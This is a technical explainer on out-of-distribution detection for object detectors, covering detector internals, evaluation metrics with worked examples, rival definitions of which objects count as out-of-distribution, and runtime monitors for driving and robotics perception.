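# Out-of-distribution inputs to object detectors and the monitoring tasks that depend on detecting them

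## How an object detector works and what out-of-distribution means for a classifier

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers choose the classes in advance and train the network on photographs in which annotators have drawn boxes round objects in those classes. Detectors run in cars, robots and surveillance cameras, where the images eventually show something that was missing from the training photographs, such as a mattress on the motorway, thick fog or mud on the lens.

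An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. A runtime monitor flags untrustworthy inputs or outputs of a deployed detector, and many monitors do this by looking for OOD inputs. The concept of OOD and the usual ways of measuring it developed mainly in work on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Detectors work differently, so this section first explains how they work.

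### One street image through a detector

A ​photograph of a street, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, shows two parked cars, three pedestrians and a shopping trolley rolling off the kerb. The detector's classes are car, bus, person and bicycle, so the cars and pedestrians are known objects and the trolley is an unknown object. The detector is a Faster R-CNN, the two-stage design from *Faster R-CNN* by Ren, He and colleagues (2015). Researchers still test OOD methods on this old design.

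The first layers turn the photograph into a grid of features, about 60 cells by 40. At each cell the network places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidate boxes. For each one it computes an "objectness" score and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit whatever is there. As Ren and colleagues define it, objectness measures whether a box holds something from the set of object classes rather than background. The name is a little misleading because the score does not measure whether the box holds an object in general.

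Dozens of candidate boxes will cover the same car. The detector removes most of these duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes those that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. This leaves about 2,000 proposals, and the detector passes the 300 highest-scoring ones to the second stage.

The second stage comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It pools the features inside each proposal and computes one probability for each of the K listed classes, plus one for a catch-all "background" class. These K + 1 probabilities add up to one. For the nearer car they might be 0.97 for car, 0.02 for bus and almost nothing for the rest. Trolley is not a listed class, so the trolley's probability has to be divided among the listed classes and background. The detector leaves the trolley out of its output if most of the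 probability goes to background, and labels it a bicycle if most goes to bicycle. Suppose background gets 0.9 here.

Next comes the confidence threshold. The detector discards every box whose class probability falls below it. Engineers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on ID test images, according to Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*; say 0.5. A second round of NMS then removes duplicates within each class. (Swapping these two steps leaves the result unchanged, because a box can only delete boxes that score lower than itself.) What remains is the set of detections:

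- car, 0.97
- car, 0.88
- person, 0.71
- person, 0.58

The last of these is a tree trunk. The output omits the other two pedestrians. One is half hidden behind a car, and its box scored 0.31, below the threshold. The other is walking so close to the first detected pedestrian that NMS removed the box as a duplicate.

Newer designs change some of these steps. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly across the whole grid. DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, outputs a fixed number of predictions and learns to predict each object only once, so it needs no NMS. It labels the remaining predictions "no object", which serves as the background class. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, but their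 own model avoids it and returns at most 300 detections per image.

### Counting what the detector got right

To call a detection correct, an evaluator needs a rule for when two boxes are close enough. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose an annotator's box round a car is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, an area of 6,000. The detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is 4,800 / 7,200 = 0.67. If the detector's box is also 10 pixels too low, the shared area shrinks to 80 × 50 = 4,000 and the total grows to 8,000. The IoU is then only 0.50, though the box can still look fairly good to the eye.

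By a common convention, a detection is correct if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class is at least 0.5 and no other detection has already been matched to that object. Any other detection is false, whether it has the wrong class, is in the wrong place, repeats an object already found or covers nothing of interest. A known object that no detection matches is a missed object, or false negative. In the street photograph, the detector makes three correct detections and one false one, and misses two objects. Its precision (the share of detections that are correct) is 3/4 and its recall (the share of known objects found) is 3/5, and neither figure includes the trolley.

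Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, so benchmarks compute them at every threshold. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes on the list. Some benchmarks, including the widely used COCO dataset of everyday photographs, also average over several IoU thresholds, which gives lower scores than an IoU threshold of 0.5 alone.

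### Training treats everything unlabelled as background

IoU is also used in training to choose examples of objects and background. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with some labelled box is above 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor with that box. Any other anchor counts as "not object" if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The remaining anchors have no effect on training. In the second stage, Girshick used proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5 as examples of the labelled class and drew background examples from those between 0.1 and 0.5.

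These rules can label a region "not object" even when it contains an object. If a shopping trolley stands in a training photograph and trolleys are not on the list, no labelled box covers it, and training pushes the detector to call that region background. *GOOD* (2022), a paper on detecting objects of any kind, explains that the model then treats similar objects as background when it is in use. The same thing happens to known objects that an annotator skipped. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) gives the example of a group of people in which only a few have boxes, so the rest become training examples of background.

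*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) offers a fairly direct test of how much this matters in practice. Its baseline was Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, trained on 20 of COCO's 80 classes. Average recall on objects from the other 60 classes, with up to 100 boxes per image and ignoring the predicted class, was 10.9%. The experimenters then changed only the source of the background examples, taking them mostly from inside labelled boxes, where unlabelled objects are less likely to appear, and recall rose to 18.0%.

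Their full method cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto a small patch of the same photograph, enlarged so that almost nothing unlabelled was left in the picture, and it reached 30.8%. These networks are old and the exact figures are out of date, but the jump from 10.9% to 18.0% came without new labels or a new architecture, so the background rule itself causes at least some of the missed detections.

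The damage also varied widely between classes. The baseline's average recall was 78.6% for bears and 0.4% for carrots. A plausible reason is that the 20 training classes included dogs, cows and other four-legged animals, but nothing closely resembling a carrot.

One could argue that a trolley is in-distribution for a detector if trolleys appeared, unlabelled, in its training photographs. This question does not arise for a classifier, because every image in its training set has a label.

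### What out-of-distribution means for a classifier

A classifier takes one image and picks one of C known classes. A test image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its true label is not among those C. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore require that the OOD images in a test share no labels with the training data. A typical test uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and takes its OOD images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

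The definition distinguishes between two kinds of change. In semantic shift, the classes themselves change, so the distribution of the label Y changes, and the distribution of the image X changes with it. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, describe a phone app that recognizes dog breeds. If a user points the phone at a sofa, the app may well label it "Bull Terrier" with high confidence.

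In covariate shift, the classes stay the same and only the appearance of the images changes. Techapanurak and Okatani give the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose image quality declines as it ages. The camera still records people and cars, but its images no longer resemble the training data.

Most work on OOD detection covers only semantic shift. Yang and colleagues explain that a classifier should cope with a change of style or weather, but however robust it is, it cannot name a class it does not have. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. The ageing camera also presents a different problem from the dog app, because its owner mostly wants to know whether accuracy has dropped and can look at a long series of images to find out. The dog app has to decide about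 the sofa from a single photograph.

### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

To decide whether an image is OOD, a monitor computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this probability tends to be lower for OOD images than for ID ones. The score is therefore useful for ranking images against each other, but it is a poor guide when taken at face value. For example, their classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise a confidence of 91%.

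Suppose the dog app scores ten photographs, five of breeds on its list and five of other things:

| Photograph | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.98 | ID |
| Poodle | 0.95 | ID |
| Sofa | 0.93 | OOD |
| Labrador | 0.91 | ID |
| Pug | 0.84 | ID |
| Cat | 0.70 | OOD |
| Spaniel at dusk | 0.62 | ID |
| Rug | 0.55 | OOD |
| Mug | 0.41 | OOD |
| Street sign | 0.30 | OOD |

With a threshold of 0.80, the app accepts four of the five dogs, but also the sofa. If the threshold were lower, it would accept both the spaniel and the cat.

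AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random ID item scores higher than a random OOD item. The five ID and five OOD items in the table form 25 pairs. The beagle and the poodle score higher than all five OOD items, the labrador and the pug score higher than four each, and the spaniel scores higher than three. The ID item therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

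In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) calculate the same quantity differently, and for boxes instead of whole images. They find the share of ID items that score below each OOD item, average these shares, and subtract the average from one. In the table, the sofa's share is 3/5, the cat's is 1/5 and the rest are zero. The average is 0.16, so the result is again 84%.

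FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD items that pass a single threshold, set to keep 95% of the ID items. Lower is better. With only five ID items, keeping 95% means keeping all of them, so the threshold must drop to the spaniel's 0.62. The sofa and the cat still pass, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID items. If a blurred lens had lowered the spaniel's score to 0.25, FPR95 would rise to 100%, while AUROC would fall only to 72%.

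Both figures depend on which OOD items the tester picked as well as on the scoring method. When Techapanurak and Okatani fine-tuned pretrained networks and tested them on images from unrelated datasets, such as cars for a network trained on dogs, all the methods they compared came close to the maximum AUROC. They then trained on 20 dog breeds and used five other breeds as OOD. The highest-probability score had an AUROC of 88.7%, while a score based on Mahalanobis distance had 78.7% at best, though it had been among the better ones on the unrelated images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

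Papers also differ in which group they call positive. Yang and colleagues treat the normal, ID items as positive, while Hendrycks and Gimpel report results both ways. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, since reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves the same pairs correctly ranked.

The choice of positive group does change other figures. In their test of CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, the area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, was 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive, using the same network and scores. FPR95 changes too. With OOD as the positive group, the threshold has to catch 95% of the OOD items, and the false positives are the ID items it flags. In the dog table, a threshold high enough to catch the sofa also flags the labrador, the pug and the spaniel, so FPR95 rises from 40% to 60%. For a monitor that looks for failures,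 and so treats them as positive, "false-alarm rate at 95% recall" is a clearer name for this second version of FPR95. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures from two papers should first check which group each paper treats as positive.

### Where a detector differs

A detector often has to find many objects in one image. The COCO training photographs that Carion and colleagues used contain seven labelled objects on average, and one contains 63. In OOD detection for detectors, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the monitor makes a decision for each detected object, whereas a classifier's monitor makes one per image.

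A detector also has a background class, which it can assign to any region, whereas the dog app must answer with a breed even for a sofa. During training, the background class includes road, sky and every object that nobody labelled.

A detector may also detect nothing in an image, whereas a classifier always produces a label that can be scored. Montoya and colleagues examined the standard OOD benchmark for detectors and found that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes produced no detections in 59% of the OOD images from one source. Those images do not affect AUROC or FPR95.

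## Deciding which objects are out of distribution

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) explains that a detector would have no OOD objects under the definition used for classifiers, which counts an input as OOD if its true label is outside the class list. A detector learns to find the foreground and ignore the background, which together cover every possible object. A shopping trolley that isn't on the class list is still part of the background, a class the detector has learned.

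Huang and colleagues work with LiDAR, a laser scanner that records a cloud of 3D points, but the argument applies equally to photographs. They leave the background out of the comparison and call an object OOD if it falls outside the training distribution of the foreground classes. Under this definition, the trolley that appeared unlabelled in the training photographs is also OOD, because it belongs to the training distribution of the background but not to that of the foreground.

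### Eight kinds of object

Every object falls into one of eight kinds, depending on whether it is foreground, whether the training data represent objects like it, and whether the detector detects it. The second distinction is necessary because no dataset covers everything. If all the data come from Europe, for instance, products that European shops don't sell will be missing.

| Kind | Example | Foreground? | Represented in training? | Detected? | OOD? |
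|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parked car, detected as a car | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Pedestrian half hidden behind a car, missed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Cyclist with a dog on his back, detected | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Person in a costume, missed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Common traffic cone, detected as a pedestrian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Common bush, ignored | No | Yes | No | Yes |
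| 7 | Uncommon bike rack, detected as a person | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Deer in the road, ignored | No | No | No | Yes |

The examples of kinds 3 to 7 come from the paper. A bush is OOD even if every training scan contains one, because everything is measured against the foreground.

Of the six OOD kinds, Huang and colleagues monitor only the three that produce a detection (the cyclist, the cone and the bike rack in the table). They leave the costumed person to separate research on false negatives. They exclude the bush and the deer because, in their view, a background object that the detector ignores has no effect on the detector or on anything that uses its output, though they add that finding such objects would still help with collecting data. They also don't treat one foreground class as OOD for another, so a bus that the detector calls a car is outside their monitor's task.

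The argument for excluding ignored background objects is convincing for the bush but not for the deer. A detector that ignores the deer is working as trained, because deer are not among its classes, but a car that relies on it may still hit the deer. Anyone adopting this argument should first check that another part of the vehicle detects obstacles of any kind.

If ignored unknowns are included, someone has to decide what counts as an object without help from the class list. In *Towards Open World Detection*, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) survey detectors that aim to find everything in a scene, whatever its class. They define an object as the smallest visible thing of at least some interest to an observer. By that definition, the bush may be an object for a gardener but not for a driver, so the specification has to include the observer too.

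### Where the three questions are hard to answer

Whether an object is foreground depends on the dataset. Huang and colleagues trained their detector on KITTI, a set of driving scans, to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. For OOD test objects, they inserted diggers, excavators, scooters and motorcycles from Waymo, another driving dataset, into KITTI scenes. Waymo labels all of these as vehicles, so an excavator that is OOD for their detector is foreground for one trained on Waymo's vehicle class.

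Whether an object counts as detected depends on the confidence threshold. The paper shows the detector classifying a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. With a threshold of 0.8, the rack would still be a detection, but the signboard would become an ignored background object, which the monitor does not have to catch.

The hardest thing to decide is whether the training data represent an object. LiDAR datasets for driving label only a handful of classes, so there is no list of the bike racks in the training scans, and it is hard to tell whether a particular rack is common. This hardly matters for the monitor when the object is in the background, because all background objects are OOD, common or not. The distinction matters a good deal for foreground objects, since an ordinary cyclist is ID and a cyclist with a dog on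 his back is OOD, but Huang and colleagues give no rule for how unusual a cyclist has to be to count as OOD.

The paper's experiments leave the insertion of unusual foreground objects to future work, so it has no evidence that any of the scores it compares can pick out the cyclist with the dog, one of the three kinds of object that the monitor is supposed to catch.

The choice of objects also affected which score performed best. On background objects in KITTI that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, a model of how densely the training features are packed had an AUROC of 91.7%, compared with 82.8% for the highest class probability. On a group of objects that KITTI marks as ignored, the density model had 85.8% and the highest class probability had 95.6%.

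### A yes-or-no label for each box

The standard benchmark for OOD detection in detectors uses a simpler definition, which Lee and colleagues state explicitly. A detection is ID when its box covers an object of a listed class and OOD when it covers an object of any other class. In their example, a detector with no giraffe class calls a giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96, which makes the detection OOD. The definition does not depend on the predicted class, so a bus that the detector wrongly calls a car is still ID.

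An advantage of the definition is that nobody has to work out what the training data represent. In four situations, however, it either doesn't determine whether an object is out of distribution or requires another decision first.

A detector can place a box on empty background, for example by reporting a person where there is only a shadow on the road. Such a box covers no object, so it is neither ID nor OOD. Lee and colleagues use these boxes only to check their score. If the score depends on objects alone, it should not separate empty patches of ID images from empty patches of OOD images, so its AUROC on those patches should be about 50%. It was within 6 points of that for three of the four combinations of ID and OOD datasets. For the fourth it was 73.5%, so there the score depended partly on which dataset the image came from.

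A box can also be in the wrong place. The definition does not specify how much of an object a box must contain to "cover" it. A box stretched over a man and the trolley he is pushing covers one known and one unknown object. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted every box, giving an average IoU of 0.64 with the original boxes, AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points. This is good evidence that moderate placement errors have little effect on how well their score performs, but it doesn't show how to label the box around the man and the trolley.

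The third difficulty is objects of a known class that look unusual. Strictly, these objects are in distribution because the definition depends only on class. A car half cut off by the edge of the image is still a car, and a person in a costume is still a person. But applying the definition requires deciding where each class ends, which is not obvious for a concrete mixer or a car towing a trailer.

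Finally, an object may have no box. Montoya and colleagues point out that a detector may mistake an unknown object for a known one or miss it. The box-level definition covers only the first case, so it leaves out the many OOD images without detections. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) reports that these make up 37% to 76% of OOD images, depending on the training data and the source of the images.

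The benchmark avoids these questions by labelling whole images. Its OOD images are supposed to contain no object of a listed class. It counts every detection on these images as OOD and every detection on an image from the ID dataset as ID. If the detector classifies a tree trunk as a person, the detection therefore counts as ID in an ID image and as OOD in an OOD image. If it classifies a trolley as a bicycle in an ID image, the detection counts as ID, which contradicts the definition.

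### Asking a second model about the predicted class

Görnhardt and colleagues propose a monitor with a stricter rule. For each class the detector has predicted, the monitor prompts SAM 3, a model that finds whatever is named in a text prompt, with the name of that class. It accepts a detection as ID only if SAM 3 finds the class in the same place. In their example, the detector labels an elephant as a cow. SAM 3 finds no cow there, so the monitor classifies the detection as OOD.

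Under this rule, the shadow is OOD because there is no person in that place. The bus is also OOD when the detector labels it a car, at least if SAM 3 can tell the two apart. Both results differ from those under the box-level definition, although Görnhardt and colleagues still evaluate their monitor with the standard benchmark.

The rule also requires the two boxes to be in the same place, defined as an IoU of at least 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 gave a slightly higher AUROC on the benchmark (97.6% instead of 97.5% with one pair of datasets), but it was rejected because ID and OOD objects never appear together in the benchmark's images, whereas they do on a real street.

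Suppose the detector labels a bike rack as a person and draws a box 120 pixels wide and 80 high. A real pedestrian stands at one end of the rack, in a box 40 pixels wide and 120 high, and the two boxes share an area of 30 × 70 = 2,100 pixels. Together they cover 9,600 + 4,800 − 2,100 = 12,300 pixels, so the IoU is 0.17. SAM 3, prompted with "person", finds the pedestrian, and the overlap confirms the bike rack as a person if the IoU threshold is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2.

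### Corner cases

One can also give an unusual truck its own label, rather than calling it ID or OOD. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, call an object a corner case when it belongs to a known class but looks little like anything in the training data. Their examples are a concrete mixer, which is a kind of truck, and a seated person when everyone in the training data is standing. They reserve OOD for objects that fit none of the learned classes, such as traffic cones, rubbish bins and animals.

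To see how much the two groups differ, Diet and colleagues collected 438 images of corner cases and about 500 of OOD objects. Each image is a small cut-out with one main object. One network assigned each cut-out a class and another drew one box in it. This is easier than full detection because it doesn't require determining whether an object is present.

The most robust of their three networks correctly classified 95.1% of ordinary pedestrians and vehicles and 89.5% of the corner cases. The average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy was 1.1 percentage points on the full set of ordinary images, with all seven classes, and 5.7 points on corner cases. In simulated heavy rain, accuracy fell much further, to 72.9%, but the gap was only 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because the numbers of classes differ, but the gap was largest for unusual objects in normal weather,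 which is a reason to test corner cases separately.

OOD objects have no correct class, so only the boxes can be compared. Average IoU with the true box was 0.86 for ordinary objects, 0.82 for corner cases and 0.80 for OOD objects. Evidently, a network that has not learned to recognize traffic cones can still draw a fairly good box around one if it must output a box, though a full detector might well ignore the same cone.

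Which objects count as OOD also depends on the class list here. Diet and colleagues trained on BDD100K, a driving dataset that has a class for trains. They removed that class because it would have made the class sizes too unequal, so trains appear among their OOD objects.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses OOD in a much wider sense. The review includes objects of unseen classes (such as a kangaroo for a detector trained in cities), known objects with unfamiliar features (such as a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer), and changes of appearance due to light or weather. Diet and colleagues, who include trailers in their extended vehicle class, treat the trailer as a corner case instead. Elsewhere, the review by Li and colleagues uses the narrower sense, in which OOD detection is mainly about unseen classes.

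A separate name for corner cases is useful because they call for different action. A car's planning software can treat a concrete mixer as a truck without much harm, and engineers can improve the detector by adding pictures of concrete mixers to the truck class. Neither works for a traffic cone, so engineers have to add a class for it or decide that the detector should ignore it.

### Images without the target object

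For some tasks, OOD has little to do with unfamiliar objects. In *EXOT*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) built a robot that places sushi on dishes passing on a conveyor belt. The robot follows one dish at a time through a camera on its hand. The dishes are unevenly spaced, and the target often leaves the picture as the hand moves. The tracking software may then lock on to the background, and the robot may put the sushi down where there is no dish.

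Kim and colleagues therefore define an image as ID if it shows the target dish and as OOD if it does not. The robot puts the sushi down only when the image is ID. An image full of familiar dishes is OOD if the target is missing, and an image of the target beside a completely unfamiliar object is ID.

The term partly fits, since only the test videos in their robot dataset have stretches without the target, so these images are new to the classifier. But the robot needs to know whether the dish is there, and "target present" and "target absent" would describe this more clearly.

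On first-person kitchen videos, Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 41% for one version of their tracker and 3% for the tracker they started from, which they describe as a 38% improvement. These results are hard to interpret because every AUROC in the comparison is below 50%, which is worse than guessing. An AUROC of 3% would normally mean that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but with its sign reversed.

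### Detectors that take their classes from a text prompt

All these definitions, except the one for the sushi robot, assume a fixed class list, which an open-vocabulary detector doesn't have. *NEST* (2026) describes such a detector as taking an image and a text prompt and drawing boxes around the objects the prompt names. It can do this because models such as CLIP turn images and text into points in a shared space, where the detector can compare a region's features with the name of any class.

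When a detector takes its classes from a text prompt, the prompt can be treated as the class list. If the prompt is "car, bus, person, bicycle", a shopping trolley is an unknown object. If the operator adds "shopping trolley", it becomes a known one, although neither the trolley nor the network has changed. A monitor for such a detector needs access to the current prompt, and a test result obtained with one prompt may not hold for another.

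Adding words only helps with objects that somebody has thought of. *NEST* similarly describes open-vocabulary detection as suited to targets known in advance, such as a bottle that a user wants to find. Its own method looks for unknown objects without being given their names. An operator could try a broader word, such as "animal" to cover deer and dogs, but the word would have to cover everything that might appear on a road.

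A second possible answer is that the list consists of everything the network learned during training. A trolley might have appeared in thousands of captioned training pictures but not be in the current prompt, which would make it familiar but unnamed. A new kind of delivery robot might be both unnamed and unfamiliar. A detector with a fixed list treats both as background. The difference could matter for an open-vocabulary detector, because adding an object's name to the prompt is more likely to help it detect the trolley than the robot. This answer is hard to apply because nobody can easily list what a very large set of captioned pictures contains.

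"Out-of-vocabulary", a term in the full title of *OOVDet* (2026), would be a reasonable name for objects that the prompt leaves out. "Out-of-distribution" could then keep its meaning of "unlike the training data".

Even with a fixed prompt, the choice of wording matters, because a detector may return different boxes for "person", "pedestrian" and "human" when all three are meant to name one class. The *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) benchmark measures this by keeping the image and intended class the same and varying only the wording, using a list of approved prompts for each class. One part has 1,000 images and 30 classes, with four prompts per class. The classes from COCO have 6.43 prompts each on average.

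Suppose a detector finds a man waiting at a bus stop when the prompt is "person" but not when it is "pedestrian". If the class is what the user meant by the prompt, the detector missed him in the second case. If the class is the exact text, one could argue that the detector was right, because a man waiting at a bus stop is not a pedestrian. The monitor based on SAM 3 has the same problem, since a poorly chosen word could lead it to reject a correct detection.

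Researchers have not yet agreed on whether "known" should refer to the prompt or to the training data, or on which wordings should count as the same class. Until they do, a test report for an open-vocabulary detector should at least include the full prompt.

### One street scene under five definitions

The following table returns to the detector with four classes (car, bus, person and bicycle) and puts the eight example objects into one street, together with a bus that the detector calls a car and a shadow that it calls a person. The columns give the labels under these five definitions:

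- "Foreground" is the definition of Huang and colleagues.
- "Box" is the box-level definition, applied to each box and not to the whole image.
- "Target" is the definition from the sushi robot. It labels whole images, so the column assumes that the camera shows only the item in that row and that the target is a person.
- "Corner case" is the scheme of Diet and colleagues.
- "Prompt check" is the rule of Görnhardt and colleagues, on the assumption that SAM 3 makes no mistakes.

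| Item and detector output | Foreground | Box | Target | Corner case | Prompt check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car, detected as a car | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID |
| Half-hidden pedestrian, missed | ID | No label | ID | ID | No label |
| Cyclist with a dog on his back, detected as a person | OOD | ID | ID | Corner case | ID |
| Pedestrian in a costume, missed | OOD | No label | ID | Corner case | No label |
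| Traffic cone, detected as a person | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Bush, ignored | OOD | No label | OOD | OOD | No label |
| Bike rack, detected as a person | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Deer, ignored | OOD | No label | OOD | OOD | No label |
| Bus, detected as a car | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD |
| Shadow, detected as a person | No label | No label | OOD | No label | OOD |

All five definitions give the same label only for the traffic cone and the bike rack. In both cases the detector makes an open-set error, reporting an unknown object as a known one.

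The choice of definition can change a monitor's results considerably. Suppose that, of the detector's six detections in this scene, a monitor flags the cyclist, the cone and the bike rack and accepts the car, the bus and the shadow. Under the foreground definition, it catches every OOD object that was detected and raises no false alarms. Under the box-level definition, it still catches both OOD detections but raises a false alarm on the cyclist, one of three ID detections. Under the prompt check, it catches only two of four OOD detections and raises a false alarm on one of the two ID detections.

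Changing the class list would change the labels again. If engineers add "traffic cone" to the list and the detector still classifies the cone as a person, the cone becomes a known object with the wrong class, like the bus. Under the box-level definition, the detection changes from OOD to ID, although the car may brake just as hard for the misclassified cone.

The bush and the deer have the same label in every column. None of the five definitions depends on where an object is or what it could do, so none distinguishes an ignored object that the car could hit from one that it will drive past. If the monitor has to catch the deer, its specification needs an extra condition, such as "any object above a certain size in the vehicle's path".

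## Deciding whether to watch for unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Fog, nightfall, a new camera or a switch from photographs to drawings causes covariate shift, which changes how objects look but not their classes, whereas a deer or a traffic cone changes what the scene contains. A car in thick fog is still a car, so a detection of it is ID under the box-level definition. But the whole image may look unlike anything in the training data, and anyone who specifies a monitor has to decide whether that alone justifies rejecting the detector's output.

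### Whether fog, night or a drawing makes an image out-of-distribution

The argument for calling such an image OOD is that engineers trust a detector because it did well on test images similar to its training images, and if none of those images showed fog, that result is no evidence about fog. The boxes may well be right, but nobody has measured how often. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) applies this reasoning to classifiers. Its monitor rejects every input from outside the training distribution, whether or not the classifier is likely to mislabel it, because the output "may not be reliable".

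*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applies a similar idea to detectors, which can fail without warning in blur, noise or bad weather. The method adds a small network that groups images by how they are degraded instead of by what they show, and measures how far a new image is from a reference. This gives one score for the whole image. The score doesn't depend on the confidence of any detection, so it is available even when the detector finds nothing.

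The argument against watching for unfamiliar inputs is that engineers expect a detector to keep working when the weather changes, and a monitor that rejects every foggy image prevents this. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial because other researchers are trying to make models robust to the same changes. They suggest a definition that allows for both aims, under which an input is OOD if the model cannot generalize to it or if it falls outside what the model is for. Nobody expects a program trained to play one game to cope with a different environment, so any change of environment can count as OOD for that program. A street detector is supposed to cope with fog, so a foggy street image counts as OOD only if the detector cannot generalize to it.

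Night is a shift only for a detector trained on daytime images. The other conditions vary greatly in how much they harm a detector. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report that a YOLOv8 detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs, 66.1% in images of rain, snow and fog, and 24.9% in line drawings. The ordinary and bad-weather images also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that bad weather is harmless, but it would be odd to treat the weather images and the drawings alike just because both are covariate shift.

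The type of harm also varies. In Diet and colleagues' tests on single-object cut-outs, heavy rain degraded classification more than box placement, while heavy fog degraded box placement more. A monitor that checks only the predicted class could therefore miss much of the damage from fog.

A specification can also determine in advance what to watch for. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They first specify its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, including clear daylight and no fog. A foggy image is then outside that domain, whether or not it is classed as OOD, and a weather sensor could raise the alarm before the detector runs.

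### Calling a set of images OOD when accuracy falls

Where the specification permits some fog, somebody still has to decide how much is too much. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how hard this is in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using a simpler change. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy at each step. Accuracy was 0.937 on the original images, 0.804 at a brightness factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4. At a factor of 2, the classifier makes about three times as many mistakes as on the original images but is still right about 80% of the time, and nothing in the images themselves determines whether they are OOD.

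Asking people to judge which images are OOD doesn't solve the problem. Guérin and colleagues discuss a benchmark that contains only images which two annotators independently labelled as OOD, so it leaves out the borderline cases on which the annotators disagreed. An image that looks strange to a person may also be easy for a network, and vice versa.

They do mention one definition without this ambiguity, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. If the user chooses 0.75, the images with a brightness factor of 2 are ID and those with a factor of 3 or 4 are OOD. The level is still arbitrary, but once the user has chosen it, anyone with labelled images can check whether a set is OOD.

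The definition suits slow changes such as the ageing of the surveillance camera. Techapanurak and Okatani describe a second system that estimates the classifier's error rate on each incoming batch of images, so the owner can retrain the classifier when the rate rises.

However, the definition cannot be used to label a single image. The classifier still gets more than half of the images right at a brightness factor of 3, where the set is OOD, and gets 19.6% wrong at a factor of 2, where the set is ID. An image also belongs to many sets. A brightened photograph of a truck belongs to both the brightened images and the truck images, and accuracy may be above 0.75 on one set and below it on the other. Shrinking the set to one image doesn't help, because accuracy is then either 0 or 1, and "OOD" would only mean that the model got that image wrong.

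### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that this last meaning is the one a runtime monitor should aim for. Let x be an image, f(x) the classifier's answer and Ω(x) the correct answer. They define the scope of the classifier as the set of all images that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An image outside this set is out-of-model-scope. The ideal monitor accepts every image in the scope and rejects every other image:

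m_f*(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise

The ideal OOD monitor has the same form, but with D_ID, the set of all images from the training distribution, in place of D_f:

m*(x) = 0 if x is in D_ID, and 1 otherwise

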